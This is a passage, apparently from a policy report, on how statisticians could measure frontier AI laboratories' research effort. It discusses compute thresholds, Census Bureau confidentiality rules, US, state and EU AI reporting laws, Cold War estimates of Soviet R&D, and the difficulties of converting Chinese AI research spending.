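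The threshold can also exclude efficient developers. On the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. A company can also stay below the threshold by training several smaller models, even if it uses just as much computing for research in total.

Defining the frontier by capability is closest to what people mean by the term, but it makes measured effort depend on success. Suppose three laboratories spend $10 billion each and all reach the frontier. The next year they spend $20 billion each and one fails to reach it. Total spending has doubled, but a survey that drops the failed laboratory would show a rise from $30 billion to only $40 billion. If prices stayed the same and algorithmic efficiency tripled, the estimated return to research would be 3.8 instead of 1.6.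 Statisticians would also have to choose capability tests and replace them once most models scored near the maximum. They could not test models that a laboratory keeps for internal use.

A named list is the easiest option to run. Statisticians can contact every company on it, and they can list a laboratory separately from the large group it belongs to. BERD staff already add some large companies to their survey by hand. But someone has to choose the names, and a list drawn up once a year will miss new laboratories.

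The best option is probably a list with published rules for joining and leaving. A company that works on general-purpose models could join once it uses more than 100 million H100-hours of research computing in a year. This equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or about 2% of what OpenAI used in 2025. Basing the threshold on total research computing also limits the error from omitting companies, since ten companies just below it would together account for less than 1 billion H100-hours. Efficient developers with a near-best model could join below the threshold. Companies would stay on the list for three years after they last qualified, so that failed projects still count.

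Laboratories joining the list would also have to report their figures for the previous year. If the laboratories already on the list go from 10 billion to 20 billion chip-hours, and a newcomer goes from 1 billion to 4 billion, counting the newcomer only in the second year makes research computing appear to grow 2.4-fold, rather than the 2.2-fold growth found by counting it in both years.

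## Confidential survey returns and compulsory reports by AI developers

Statisticians could send a survey to every frontier AI laboratory, but the law might stop them from publishing the total. When a total covers only a few companies, each can subtract its own figure and estimate what its rivals spend. Regulators can demand figures for their own use from AI developers, but the one American plan for regular reports on computing lost its legal basis in January 2025, and the state laws that followed mostly require reports of accidents.

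### When the Census Bureau withholds a total

Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the Census Bureau, forbids "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. Sullivan explains in a research paper for the bureau that this also rules out summary tables from which a reader could work out one company's details. Title 26, the tax code, further protects BERD returns.

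Wang (2015), in *eConfidentiality*, describes the test that the bureau uses for its Economic Census, a count of American businesses every five years. It is called the p-percent rule, and the bureau presumably uses something similar for BERD. Statisticians take the total for one cell of a table, subtract the figures of the two largest companies, and withhold the total if

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

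Suppose three laboratories spend $50 billion, $30 billion and $5 billion on research, and p is 15. The total is $85 billion, and subtracting the two largest amounts leaves $5 billion. That is less than $7.5 billion, which is 15% of the largest amount, so the bureau withholds the total.

The test measures how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest laboratory's spending. If that company saw the total of $85 billion, it could subtract its own $30 billion and know that the largest laboratory spent at most $55 billion, which is only 10% above the true figure. With p set at 15, the bureau wants that estimate to be at least 15% too high.

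The bureau keeps the value of p secret because a rival could use it. Suppose the third laboratory spent $15 billion instead of $5 billion, which would allow the bureau to publish a total of $95 billion. The second-largest laboratory would conclude that the largest spent at most $65 billion. If it also knew that p was 15, it could infer that the remainder was at least 15% of the largest figure and lower that limit to $56.5 billion.

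A total for frontier AI could pass the test if the companies' spending were even enough. If five laboratories spent $25 billion, $19 billion, $10 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion, the remainder after subtracting the two largest amounts would be $22 billion. The rule would require only $3.75 billion, so the bureau could publish the total of $66 billion. Some agencies also set a minimum number of respondents. The American farm statistics service, for example, withholds figures that cover fewer than three farms.

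Breakdowns of the total would fail the confidentiality test much sooner than the total itself. A line for independent laboratories might contain only OpenAI and Anthropic, and with two companies the remainder after subtracting the two largest contributions is always zero.

Published accounts also weaken the protection, because the rule assumes that each company knows only its own figure. In the example with a total of $95 billion, suppose the third laboratory files a prospectus showing that it spent $15 billion. The second-largest laboratory can then subtract that figure and its own from the total and learn that the largest spent exactly $50 billion.

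### Why a second figure has to go

Withholding one figure does not protect it if readers can calculate it from the rest of the table. The amounts below are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Industry | Research spending | What the bureau publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | 85 | Withheld |
| Other software companies | 200 | 200 |
| Chipmakers | 60 | Withheld |
| Total | 345 | 345 |

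If the bureau withheld only the first figure, anyone could calculate it as 345 − 200 − 60 = 85. If it also withholds the chipmakers' figure, readers know only that the two industries spent a combined $145 billion. The chipmakers' figure would pass the p-percent rule by itself, but the bureau withholds it because it is smaller than the figure for other software companies, so less information is lost.

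Statisticians have to withhold more figures when a table has columns as well as rows. The AI tables in the BERD survey, for example, have separate columns for research that companies paid for themselves and research that others paid for. To hide one figure, statisticians must also withhold another in its row and another in its column. Those figures need protection too, so hiding one often means removing at least four. The bureau uses optimisation software to choose which figures to withhold so that readers lose as little information as possible. According to Wang, the Economic Census has 18 sectors, each with about a million figures that fail the first test.

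New publications can also reveal confidential figures that earlier ones concealed, and the Census Bureau issued 1,513 separate releases from the 2012 Economic Census. Changing the list of frontier laboratories would create the same problem if statisticians published one year's total under both the old and new definitions. If the totals were $60 billion and $64 billion, and the only change was the addition of one company, readers could work out that it spent $4 billion. Statisticians could wait until they can add several companies of similar size at once, or publish only a growth rate under the new definition.

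### Hidden figures in the AI tables

NCSES already hides some figures in the BERD tables on AI research. In 2020 and 2021 it gave ranges for some industries. In 2022 it replaced the ranges with the letter D, which marks data withheld to avoid disclosing a company's operations. The figure for online retail, which NCSES calls electronic shopping and electronic auctions, was hidden in all three years. The last column shows the total for all nonmanufacturing industries minus the published figures for individual industries.

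| Year | AI research in online retail | Other hidden industries outside manufacturing | Combined total of the hidden industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0–1,264 million | Real estate | $1,260 million |
| 2021 | $0–1,769 million | Real estate, transport, miscellaneous services | $1,765 million |
| 2022 | Withheld | Transport, miscellaneous services | $1,488 million |

In the NCSES tables for 2020 and 2021, the top of the range is almost exactly the figure a reader can find by subtraction. The $4 million difference is about what rounding would produce. Readers therefore learned nothing from these ranges that they could not work out from the rest of the table, and careful readers lost very little when NCSES switched to the letter D.

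Other ranges were much more useful. In 2021 NCSES put AI research by makers of miscellaneous computer and electronic products at between $2.111 billion and $2.236 billion, a gap of only 6%. But the same table put all research in online retail, not just AI, at between $5.9 billion and $24 billion.

Withholding some industries' figures does not affect the national AI total, and the withheld figures outside manufacturing made up only 4% to 6% of it. Missing answers are a much bigger weakness of that total. Confidentiality would matter far more if the survey added a category for frontier AI, because a few companies would make up the entire category.

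### Ways to publish more

Statisticians could choose a range to publish instead of leaving readers to work one out by subtraction. For the laboratories that spend $50 billion, $30 billion and $5 billion, they could publish a total of "$80 billion to $90 billion". The second-largest laboratory could subtract its own $30 billion, but would learn only that the largest spent no more than $60 billion, which is 20% too high and outside the 15% margin. Forecasters could still use such a range. If research effort grew between 2.2-fold and 2.8-fold in a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the return to research would be between 1.1 and 1.4, which is precise enough to show that efficiency grew faster than effort.

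Adding smaller companies to the group also helps it pass the test, because the three laboratories need only another $2.5 billion of spending by others. Suppose the bureau adds smaller AI developers that spend $10 billion in total. If the laboratories double their spending and the smaller developers' spending stays the same, the total rises from $95 billion to $180 billion, or 1.9-fold instead of twofold. Forecasters could tolerate that error. A much broader group is no use to them, as the BERD survey's $65 billion for all AI research shows.

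Delaying publication makes a figure less sensitive, because frontier laboratories grow so fast that a two-year-old budget is of little use to a competitor. But the wording of Title 13 makes no exception for old figures, so waiting would not in itself allow the bureau to publish a total. Delay would also deprive forecasters of the recent data they need most.

Companies could instead agree to publication, although not every agency accepts this. The farm statistics service, for example, does not allow it for its census. In the example with a total of $85 billion, only the largest laboratory would need to agree. It could use the total to estimate that the second-largest spent at most $35 billion, but this is 17% too high, which is enough error when p is 15. Laboratories that have already published accounts have less to lose by agreeing. Those that have not may still find it awkward to refuse,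 because if two of three laboratories agree and the third does not, the missing total may look like the third's fault.

The bureau can also add random noise. Wang reports that it adopted noise for some business surveys after a proposal in 2010, but not for the Economic Census. In one version, statisticians multiply each company's figure by a secret factor before adding up. With factors of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, the three laboratories' figures become $55 billion, $27 billion and $5.5 billion, and the published total is $87.5 billion. Noise cancels out poorly among so few companies, so the level could be wrong by up to 10%. But if each company kept the same factor every year, the growth rate would be nearly right. If all three doubled their spending, for example, the published total would also double. This may be the best option for a forecaster who cares mainly about growth.

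Approved researchers can already study the original returns at secure centres, which are partnerships between federal statistical agencies and research institutions. According to NCSES, the Census Bureau judges each proposal on its benefit to the bureau, scientific merit, feasibility and risk of disclosure. Inside the centre, a researcher could calculate the exact return to research for each laboratory. Taking results out is harder because they must not reveal companies' confidential information. NCSES notes that even its own summary of the 2023 results went through a disclosure review. A project on five companies might produce a single averaged growth rate, or a finding that press estimates were about right, but not a table of figures for each laboratory.

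### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The United States came close to having regular reports on frontier computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls and studies the defence industry, proposed a compulsory scheme on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The Federal Register (2024) published the full text two days later. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 had told the department to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government study whether American industry can supply the military.

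A company would have had to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire or own a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the second threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

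Companies would have emailed a notice each quarter, 15 days after the quarter ended. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to reply, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company that stopped all such activity would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, or at least 330 hours each if there were 15, compared with less than three hours for the BERD form.

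The timetable would have provided data on research effort much sooner than the BERD survey, whose results take 20 months, and the six-month plans would have shown some of the growth in advance. The scheme also covered the foreign branches of American companies, whose research BERD excludes from its domestic total.

The questions were less helpful. BIS listed four topics:

- training activities and the security around them;
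- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- the results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave;
- other information about safety, reliability and national security.

None of these topics covers research staff or the computing used for experiments, but BIS could have asked about them because its list was open-ended. BIS also planned to run the scheme under an existing approval for industry surveys, most of which ask about employment, finances and R&D.

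Reports on training runs alone would have missed most research. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 93 million chip-hours. OpenAI's research computing in 2025, 4.7 billion chip-hours by the lower estimate, would have been enough for about 50 such runs. A laboratory could have done a lot of experimental work in smaller runs without reporting any of it as a training run. Reports on clusters would have covered more, since the executive order required companies to give each large cluster's location and total computing power. They would still not have shown how each cluster's time was divided between research and customers.

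The confidentiality terms were strict but differed from the survey's. The Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the President decides that keeping the information secret would harm national defence. However, it does not limit the government to statistical uses, and BIS wanted the answers partly to decide whether to intervene in the industry.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. BIS had sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it identified as developers of large models. The government may therefore hold confidential answers from one survey but no time series.

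### What developers have to report in late 2026

Federal policy now relies on developers' cooperation. An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets them give the government access to certain advanced models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that officials will also run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and that the order rules out using this system to create compulsory licensing. The tests measure what a finished model can do, not the staff and computing that went into it.

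Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report, though members have introduced bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which two Republican members of the House introduced in July with Democratic support. It would require audits, incident reports and documents describing each model, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

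State laws and European rules already require some reports. The table sets out what each one could contribute to a measure of research effort.

| Rule | In force | What companies report | Use for measuring effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Serious safety incidents, risk summaries | Almost none |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Identity, ownership, serious safety incidents | A list of companies |
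| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Training compute, training time and energy use, if the regulator asks | Computing for finished models |
| EU data centre reporting | Since 2024 | Yearly electricity use and installed capacity of each site | Upper limit on computing in the EU |

According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone could die imminently.

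New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The last item could occasionally reveal that a laboratory uses an unreleased model for its own research, but not how much.

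New York's other requirements may be more useful. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately held, their owners. They also pay a share of the regulator's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the new oversight office based those shares on computing, it would have to collect computing figures. An earlier version of the law came closer to this by defining large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the March amendments replaced that test.

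The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly covers the amount of computing. A developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents that include the amount of computing used for training, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. These documents describe individual models, so they contain little information about experiments that never led to a model.

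EU energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report once a year. That is enough power for only a few hundred advanced chips, so every large AI site should be above the threshold. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for each site confidential. In the United States, utilities report their electricity sales by broad type of customer to the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency. Data centres mostly fall into the commercial category, together with offices and shops. Neither system separates AI from other computing, or AI research from AI services to customers.

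### Whether statisticians may use the reports

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* describes separate statutes that guide individual US statistical agencies, with central oversight from the White House budget office. The Census Bureau and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, but a report to one does not automatically go to the other.

Title 13 allows the Census Bureau to ask other federal agencies for information and to acquire records from states, so it could ask New York for its list of developers. It is less clear whether the agency that holds a report may share it. If Commerce had collected figures under the Defense Production Act, its lawyers would have had to decide whether giving them to the Census Bureau counted as disclosure. A future reporting law could settle this with one sentence permitting statistical use.

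European statisticians are in a stronger position because EU law gives Eurostat and national statistical offices a right of access to the government records they need for official statistics. But the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in the documents it receives, and it is unclear which rule would prevail if Eurostat asked the AI Office for training compute figures. Even if Eurostat received them, it would have difficulty publishing totals without revealing individual companies' figures, since few companies train models above 10²⁵ operations.

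### Candour and enforcement

A company has more reason to tell the truth to a statistician than to a regulator. Suppose a laboratory used slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Telling a regulator would bring new duties, so the laboratory has a reason to choose a counting method that puts the run below the threshold. It has nothing to gain from a lower number in a confidential survey. BIS anticipated one way of undercounting. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and a company that counted this as one operation would report half as many. The proposal therefore specified that each such step counts as two operations.

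Regulators have better ways to discover false answers than statistical agencies do. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect a company's books and premises and take sworn testimony. New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, although private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Census Bureau analysts can telephone a company about a strange figure, but they will probably accept a plausible one. Promising confidentiality also doesn't help if a company does not know how many chip-hours its researchers used. Such a company may keep proper records only if it is audited or threatened with an audit.

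Information can safely pass only from regulators to statisticians. Statisticians could use the compulsory reports to check survey answers, but if they gave those answers to regulators, companies would start treating the survey as part of an investigation.

While investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company, the Federal Trade Commission demanded the company's own copies of its census forms. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the company had to hand them over, because the law protected only the copies that the Census Bureau held. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year.

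Under one-way sharing, a statistician who discovered that a laboratory had reported 2 billion chip-hours to the survey and only 1 billion to a safety regulator would have to keep the discrepancy confidential. People who want strict oversight of AI may find that unacceptable. But if a statistician told the regulator even once, other laboratories would have reason to give the same low figure to both, and the survey would lose its main advantage.

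Statisticians could start by asking regulators for developers' names instead of sensitive figures. New York's statements could reveal new developers much sooner than the register that kept xAI out of the BERD survey in its first year. If New York counts only companies with large revenue, the statements would still miss a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. A registration rule based on computing would cover that laboratory as soon as it used enough chips to reach the threshold.

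## Countries that publish little: the Soviet Union then and China now

The American government can order a laboratory in California to report its chips, but it has no such power over one in Beijing. A world figure for frontier AI therefore needs estimates for countries that publish little, or whose figures do not fit the categories other countries use. Western governments had the same problem with the Soviet Union, and after two decades of work their estimates of its military and space research still differed by as much as a factor of four. China publishes far more than the Soviet Union did, but its official figures do not show what its AI laboratories spend.

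### Counting Soviet research from outside

Freeman and Young (1965) compared research in Western Europe, North America and the Soviet Union for 1962 in *The research and development effort*, published by the OECD. The subtitle describes the comparison as "experimental". Experts did not agree on the Frascati Manual until 1963, so no country had collected its 1962 figures under the finished rules. Freeman and Young compared staff as well as spending, which gave them a check that did not depend on the exchange rate.

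According to Godin, a historian of science statistics, military needs drove the early figures used in these comparisons, and studies of the gap between the OECD countries and the Soviet Union soon brought them into political debate. By 1971 the US Defense Department was telling Congress that the Soviet Union spent about $10 billion a year on military research, against about $7 billion in the United States. A Senate subcommittee asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, to check the claim, and they responded with *Comparison of Military Research and Development Expenditures* (1971).

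The Defense Department's estimate started from a line in the Soviet budget called "Science". Until 1958 Soviet figures showed how much of the line was itemised and how much was secret. After that, American intelligence analysts extended the trend from 1950 to 1957. A companion study, the General Accounting Office's *Department of Defense Methodology for Assessing United States and Soviet Union Military*, gives enough figures to follow the calculation for 1965, with each ruble converted at $2:

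1. The published science budget was $8.4 billion. On the extended trend, $6.4 billion of it, or 76%, was secret.
2. National spending on science from all sources, including new buildings and equipment, was $14.0 billion.
3. Applying the 76% to this total gives $10.6 billion for military, space and atomic energy research.
4. The United States would have had to spend an estimated $4.0 billion to reproduce the Soviet civil space programme. Subtracting this leaves $6.6 billion for military research.

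The auditors had to reconstruct the third step because the intelligence agencies would not let them see the supporting documents. Their estimate of $10.6 billion is almost identical to the agencies' $10.5 billion, so the secret estimate was probably based on little more than published budget data and an old trend.

### Where the Soviet estimates could go wrong

The calculation treats everything secret as military, space or atomic research. But Nimitz (1963), in *Soviet Expenditures on Scientific Research*, concluded that the secret part of the budget paid mainly for industrial research, including some high-priority civilian work. The estimate also depends on the extended trend in the secret share. Holding the share at its 1960 level of 70% would lower the estimate of military research in 1965 from $6.6 billion to $5.8 billion.

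The exchange rate made a much larger difference. Soviet science spending in 1965 was about 7 billion rubles. That is $7.8 billion at the official rate of $1.11 per ruble, which most experts thought was far too low for research. Experts used rates from $1.30 to $3.50, so the same spending could be worth between $9.1 billion and $24.5 billion.

The analysts could see too few individual programmes to estimate the cost of weapons research directly, so they subtracted civil space from the total for military, space and atomic research. Subtracting one estimate from another magnified the errors. The agencies estimated that between 1968 and 1972 the total rose from $13 billion to $17 billion and civil space fell from $5 billion to $4 billion, which meant that military research rose from $8 billion to $13 billion. That was an increase of about 60% in the part that worried Congress, compared with about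 30% in the total.

Defense officials believed that comparing weapons gave them an independent check on their spending estimates. They compared about 100 weapons systems and found that the United States had stayed two to three years ahead from 1960 to 1968. They reasoned that both sides must have made about the same effort, since neither had gained on the other. Their spending estimates put the United States ahead by 11% over the period, or by as much as 31% after an adjustment for inflation, which they considered close enough to equal.

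This check proves very little. The officials told the General Accounting Office that they would adjust the exchange rate until the rubles matched the dollar cost of what the Soviet Union had built. Setting the rate that way makes spending and results agree automatically. Equal progress does not imply equal effort either, since Soviet scientists reportedly had worse equipment and few computers. The auditors accepted that the method might show trends and rough magnitudes, but doubted that it could measure a spending gap.

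Counting people avoided the exchange rate, but the counts disagreed. In one statement covering the late 1960s, the Defense Department reported 550,000 full-time research scientists in the Soviet Union and 540,000 in the United States. In another, it reported 745,000 scientists and engineers employed in research in the Soviet Union and 515,000 in the United States. The Soviet lead was 2% by the first count and 45% by the second. The auditors suspected that one statement used full-time equivalents and the other a headcount.

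*A Manpower, Budget, Structure, Synergism (MBSS) Model* (Brown, 1983) compared the main methods in use by the early 1980s. In a 1968 study, Nimitz applied the American share of scientists and engineers to Soviet employment in each industry. She estimated that defence and space took 3.0 to 4.3 billion of the 7.8 billion rubles spent on research. William Lee, a former CIA analyst, multiplied the research workforce by average pay, added the cost of materials, buildings and university research, and subtracted 75% of the published science budget, which he treated as civilian. His figures were much higher, partly because he believed that bank loans and money for prototypes and test ranges paid for research outside the science budget.

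The four-to-one spread comes from Brown's comparison, and he attributes part of it to analysts defining "R&D" differently. Some estimates also covered space and others did not. The CIA told Congress in 1978 that military research was "the least reliable of our estimates". Brown preferred to compare scientific manpower, which avoided the doubtful exchange rate, but he then multiplied it by factors based on judgements of how well each country controlled its priorities and resources.

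### What Soviet disclosures settled

In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev told the Soviet parliament that defence would cost 77.3 billion rubles that year, almost four times the figure in the published budget. About a fifth of this, 15.3 billion rubles, was for research. The CIA had put research at almost a quarter of Soviet defence spending in 1978 and at about 15% in 1981, so the share in Gorbachev's figures fell between its two estimates. The published budget had been a far worse guide than the outside estimates. According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders reported cuts in military spending while secretly continuing to build up, so the published figures were not even a reliable guide to whether spending was rising or falling.

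The archives did not produce a single correct series. Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* examines a 1982 document whose figures for total defence spending are higher than anyone had proposed, but finds many puzzles in them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *R&D indicators* (2015) puts Soviet research spending at around 5% of GDP in 1990 and cites estimates that 60% to 80% of it went to the military-industrial complex. The analysts' 76% for 1965 is within that range, but so is 60%, which would have cut their estimate of military research from $6.6 billion to $4.4 billion.

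Soviet prices measured cost poorly, so even an honest budget in rubles would have needed interpretation. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* recounts how the agency built its own national accounts for the Soviet Union from handbooks, journals and newspapers. Analysts of Chinese AI have better data, because Chinese companies buy many of their inputs at market prices and some publish audited accounts.

### What China's research statistics cover

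Each autumn, China's statistics bureau publishes the country's total research spending for the previous year. The total covers companies, government institutes and universities, and came to about 3.6 trillion yuan in 2024. In Science|Business' *Puzzle stumps statisticians*, Changlin Gao, a science counsellor at China's mission to the EU, says that the government has translated the Frascati Manual and follows it. Caroline Wagner, a professor at Ohio State University, disagrees, pointing out that the state has more control over large technology companies in China, which makes it hard to tell government research money from private.

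The main gap for frontier AI is in the breakdown by industry. The bureau's yearly bulletin gives figures for branches of manufacturing, mining and utilities, but not for software. The OECD's industry data also appear to have no Chinese figures for information services or research services. Statisticians would normally place an AI laboratory in one of these two industries.

Anyone who wants a figure for research spending in Chinese service industries therefore has to subtract manufacturing from the business total. This can give implausible results, as a dispute that became public in 2023 showed. China had reported that business research spending grew by 10% in 2020, to 1.87 trillion yuan, while spending in manufacturing fell by 1.4%, to 1.47 trillion. These figures implied that spending in all other industries rose by 99% in one year, to about 400 billion yuan. The OECD thought this improbable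 and withheld Chinese research data for 2019 onwards.

Gao replied that the yearbook contained mistakes and that manufacturing research was between 1.60 trillion and 1.65 trillion yuan. His figures left between 220 billion and 270 billion yuan for all other industries combined, an increase of between 10% and 35%. Raising the manufacturing figure by about a tenth therefore cut the figure for the other industries by a third or more. An analyst who used the first figures to follow Chinese AI would have mistaken an error in the manufacturing data for a boom.

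The OECD also questioned a 42% rise in the number of university researchers in 2019, when university research budgets rose by only 23%. Gao answered that research costs less in Chinese universities than in Europe. Lower costs could explain why spending per researcher was low, but not why it fell by 13% in a single year. Universities may have hired many junior staff, or changed whom they counted.

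The National Science Board used the OECD's latest data to conclude that China overtook the United States in 2024 as the country that performs the most research, so the OECD must have since resumed publishing at least the total, which does not show AI separately.

### Outside estimates of Chinese AI research

With no official figure, researchers have added up grants, company accounts and investment plans. In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's CSET used published budgets and grant programmes to estimate that the Chinese government had spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018. This contradicted widespread claims that the government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

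The study's estimate of civilian spending ranged from $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion, a little over a threefold range. Its estimate of defence spending ranged from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, a ninefold range. As in the Soviet case, secrecy made the defence estimate the least certain. The study also covered only public spending in 2018, and companies have done most of the work on China's large models since then.

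Newer estimates are larger mainly because they measure something other than research spending. In June 2025 analysts at Bank of America forecast that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan (up to $98 billion) in AI that year, with more than half coming from the government. This figure is capital expenditure, which includes data centres that serve customers and chips that will last for years, so it could be many times larger than research spending.

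Company accounts come closer to measuring AI research. Annual reports put research spending in 2024 at about 70.7 billion yuan for Tencent and 22.1 billion for Baidu. Alibaba reports 57.2 billion yuan of "product development expenses" for the year to March 2025. Together, the three spent roughly $21 billion at the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. That total includes work on games, online shops, maps and driverless cars, and none of the three companies publishes a separate figure for its AI laboratory.

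The sum is still useful as an upper limit. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent only slightly more on all their research than OpenAI's research expense of about $19 billion in 2025. Long puts research spending by the 56 Chinese software and computer services companies in the EU's Scoreboard for 2024 at $36.3 billion, about an eighth of the American total. So at market exchange rates, Chinese internet companies cannot have spent anywhere near as much on frontier research as the leading American companies have since.

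The upper limit leaves out some important developers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains large models, is private and does not publish full accounts. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, publishes no accounts. Huawei, also private, publishes an annual report, but its research budget of about 180 billion yuan in 2024 covers phones, chips and network equipment as well as AI. The most detailed figures still come from Z.ai and MiniMax, two of the smaller laboratories, which disclosed them when they listed in Hong Kong.

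### Salaries and chips need different exchange rates

The National Science Board's figure of $1.028 trillion for Chinese research spending in 2024 converts yuan to dollars at purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. That rate is about 3.5 yuan to the dollar. At the market exchange rate, China's 3.6 trillion yuan would be $500 billion, about half of what the United States spent.

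Neither the market exchange rate nor purchasing power parity suits the whole budget when measuring research effort. A laboratory in Hangzhou can hire an engineer for much less than a laboratory in San Francisco can, so the market rate understates how many engineers its budget pays for. But it has to buy imported chips at world prices, so purchasing power parity would make it appear to own twice as many chips as it does.

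Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 3.6 billion yuan on salaries and 3.6 billion on imported chips that it uses up within the year. The next year it spends the same on salaries and 14.4 billion yuan on chips. The table converts these amounts into billions of dollars, with a parity rate of 3.6 yuan per dollar to keep the numbers simple.

| Exchange rate | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
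| Market rate of 7.2 for everything | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |
| Parity rate of 3.6 for everything | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5-fold |
| 3.6 for salaries, 7.2 for chips | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0-fold |

Using either single rate misstates growth as well as the level, because both rates give salaries too little weight relative to chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year, the return to research would be 1.2 with a single rate and 1.6 with separate rates.

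Analysts of Soviet research had already tried separate ruble-dollar rates for different kinds of spending. Brown reproduces a set that the economist Robert Campbell used for 1976. A ruble of research pay was worth about $6.25, because Soviet scientists earned so little, while a ruble of equipment was worth about $3 and a ruble of construction about $1.40. At these rates, shifting money from buildings to staff would have bought much more research effort with the same budget.

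Long adjusts for wages by multiplying all Chinese research spending by 2.3, because a budget that pays for one research worker in the United States pays for 2.3 in China. This raises China's share of research in nine advanced industries from 13% to 25%, compared with 45% for the United States. Long writes in her summary that the Chinese figure is 20% below the American one, but the gap is 20 percentage points, which makes adjusted Chinese spending about 44% lower.

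For AI, the same adjustment would raise Chinese spending on software research from $36 billion to about $83 billion. That is certainly too much, because the adjustment treats spending on chips as if it were spending on salaries. The ratio may also be too high for the best AI researchers, who can move abroad and whose pay depends on offers from American companies.

Chips may also need their own exchange rate. If export controls force a Chinese laboratory to pay 50% more than an American one for the same chip, the right conversion is 10.8 yuan to the dollar, which makes the laboratory's computing budget smaller than it would be at the market rate. Counting chip-hours would be simpler because they need no exchange rate.

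### Research spread across several countries

Even with perfect exchange rates, statisticians would still have to decide which country to credit with the research. A company with its headquarters in Beijing might spend $150 million on researchers there, $100 million on researchers in California and $250 million on rented chips in Malaysia. The Beijing office pays for the chips. The table shows how three rules would divide this research among countries, in millions of dollars.

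| Rule | China | United States | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's headquarters, as in the EU Scoreboard | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the researchers work, with the chips as one of their costs | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Where each researcher and chip is | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The first rule, which goes by headquarters, shows who decides what to research and who owns the results. The second, from the Frascati Manual, shows where the research jobs are. The third shows a government what it could tax, regulate or cut off.

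All three rules give the same total of $500 million, but mixing them causes errors. If an analyst takes the American figure from the BERD survey, which covers work done in the United States, and the Chinese figure from company accounts, the total is $600 million because both figures include the researchers in California. If both figures come from national surveys and the Beijing office excludes the rent as a foreign cost, the total is only $250 million.

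Combining the BERD survey's domestic figure with Chinese company accounts would also leave out the research that American companies do abroad.

Ownership can also be hard to determine. Alibaba and Tencent run their businesses from China but are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a rule based on registration would assign their AI research there. If the imaginary company moved its headquarters to Singapore, the first rule would reassign all $500 million to Singapore, even though no researchers or chips had moved.

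A world total for a few dozen laboratories does not need any of these rules. Estimating each company's worldwide staff and chip-hours once and adding them up is safer. Analysts who want national figures can assign staff to the country where they work and chip-hours to the country where the chips run, and keep the two series separate.

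## Turning spending into a quantity of research effort

A forecaster with separate series for staff and chip-hours still has to combine them into one measure of effort. Most laboratories disclose only what they spent, so the forecaster also has to remove the effect of price changes from the spending figures. At frontier laboratories, competition for a small number of AI researchers has raised pay, while computing has become much cheaper.

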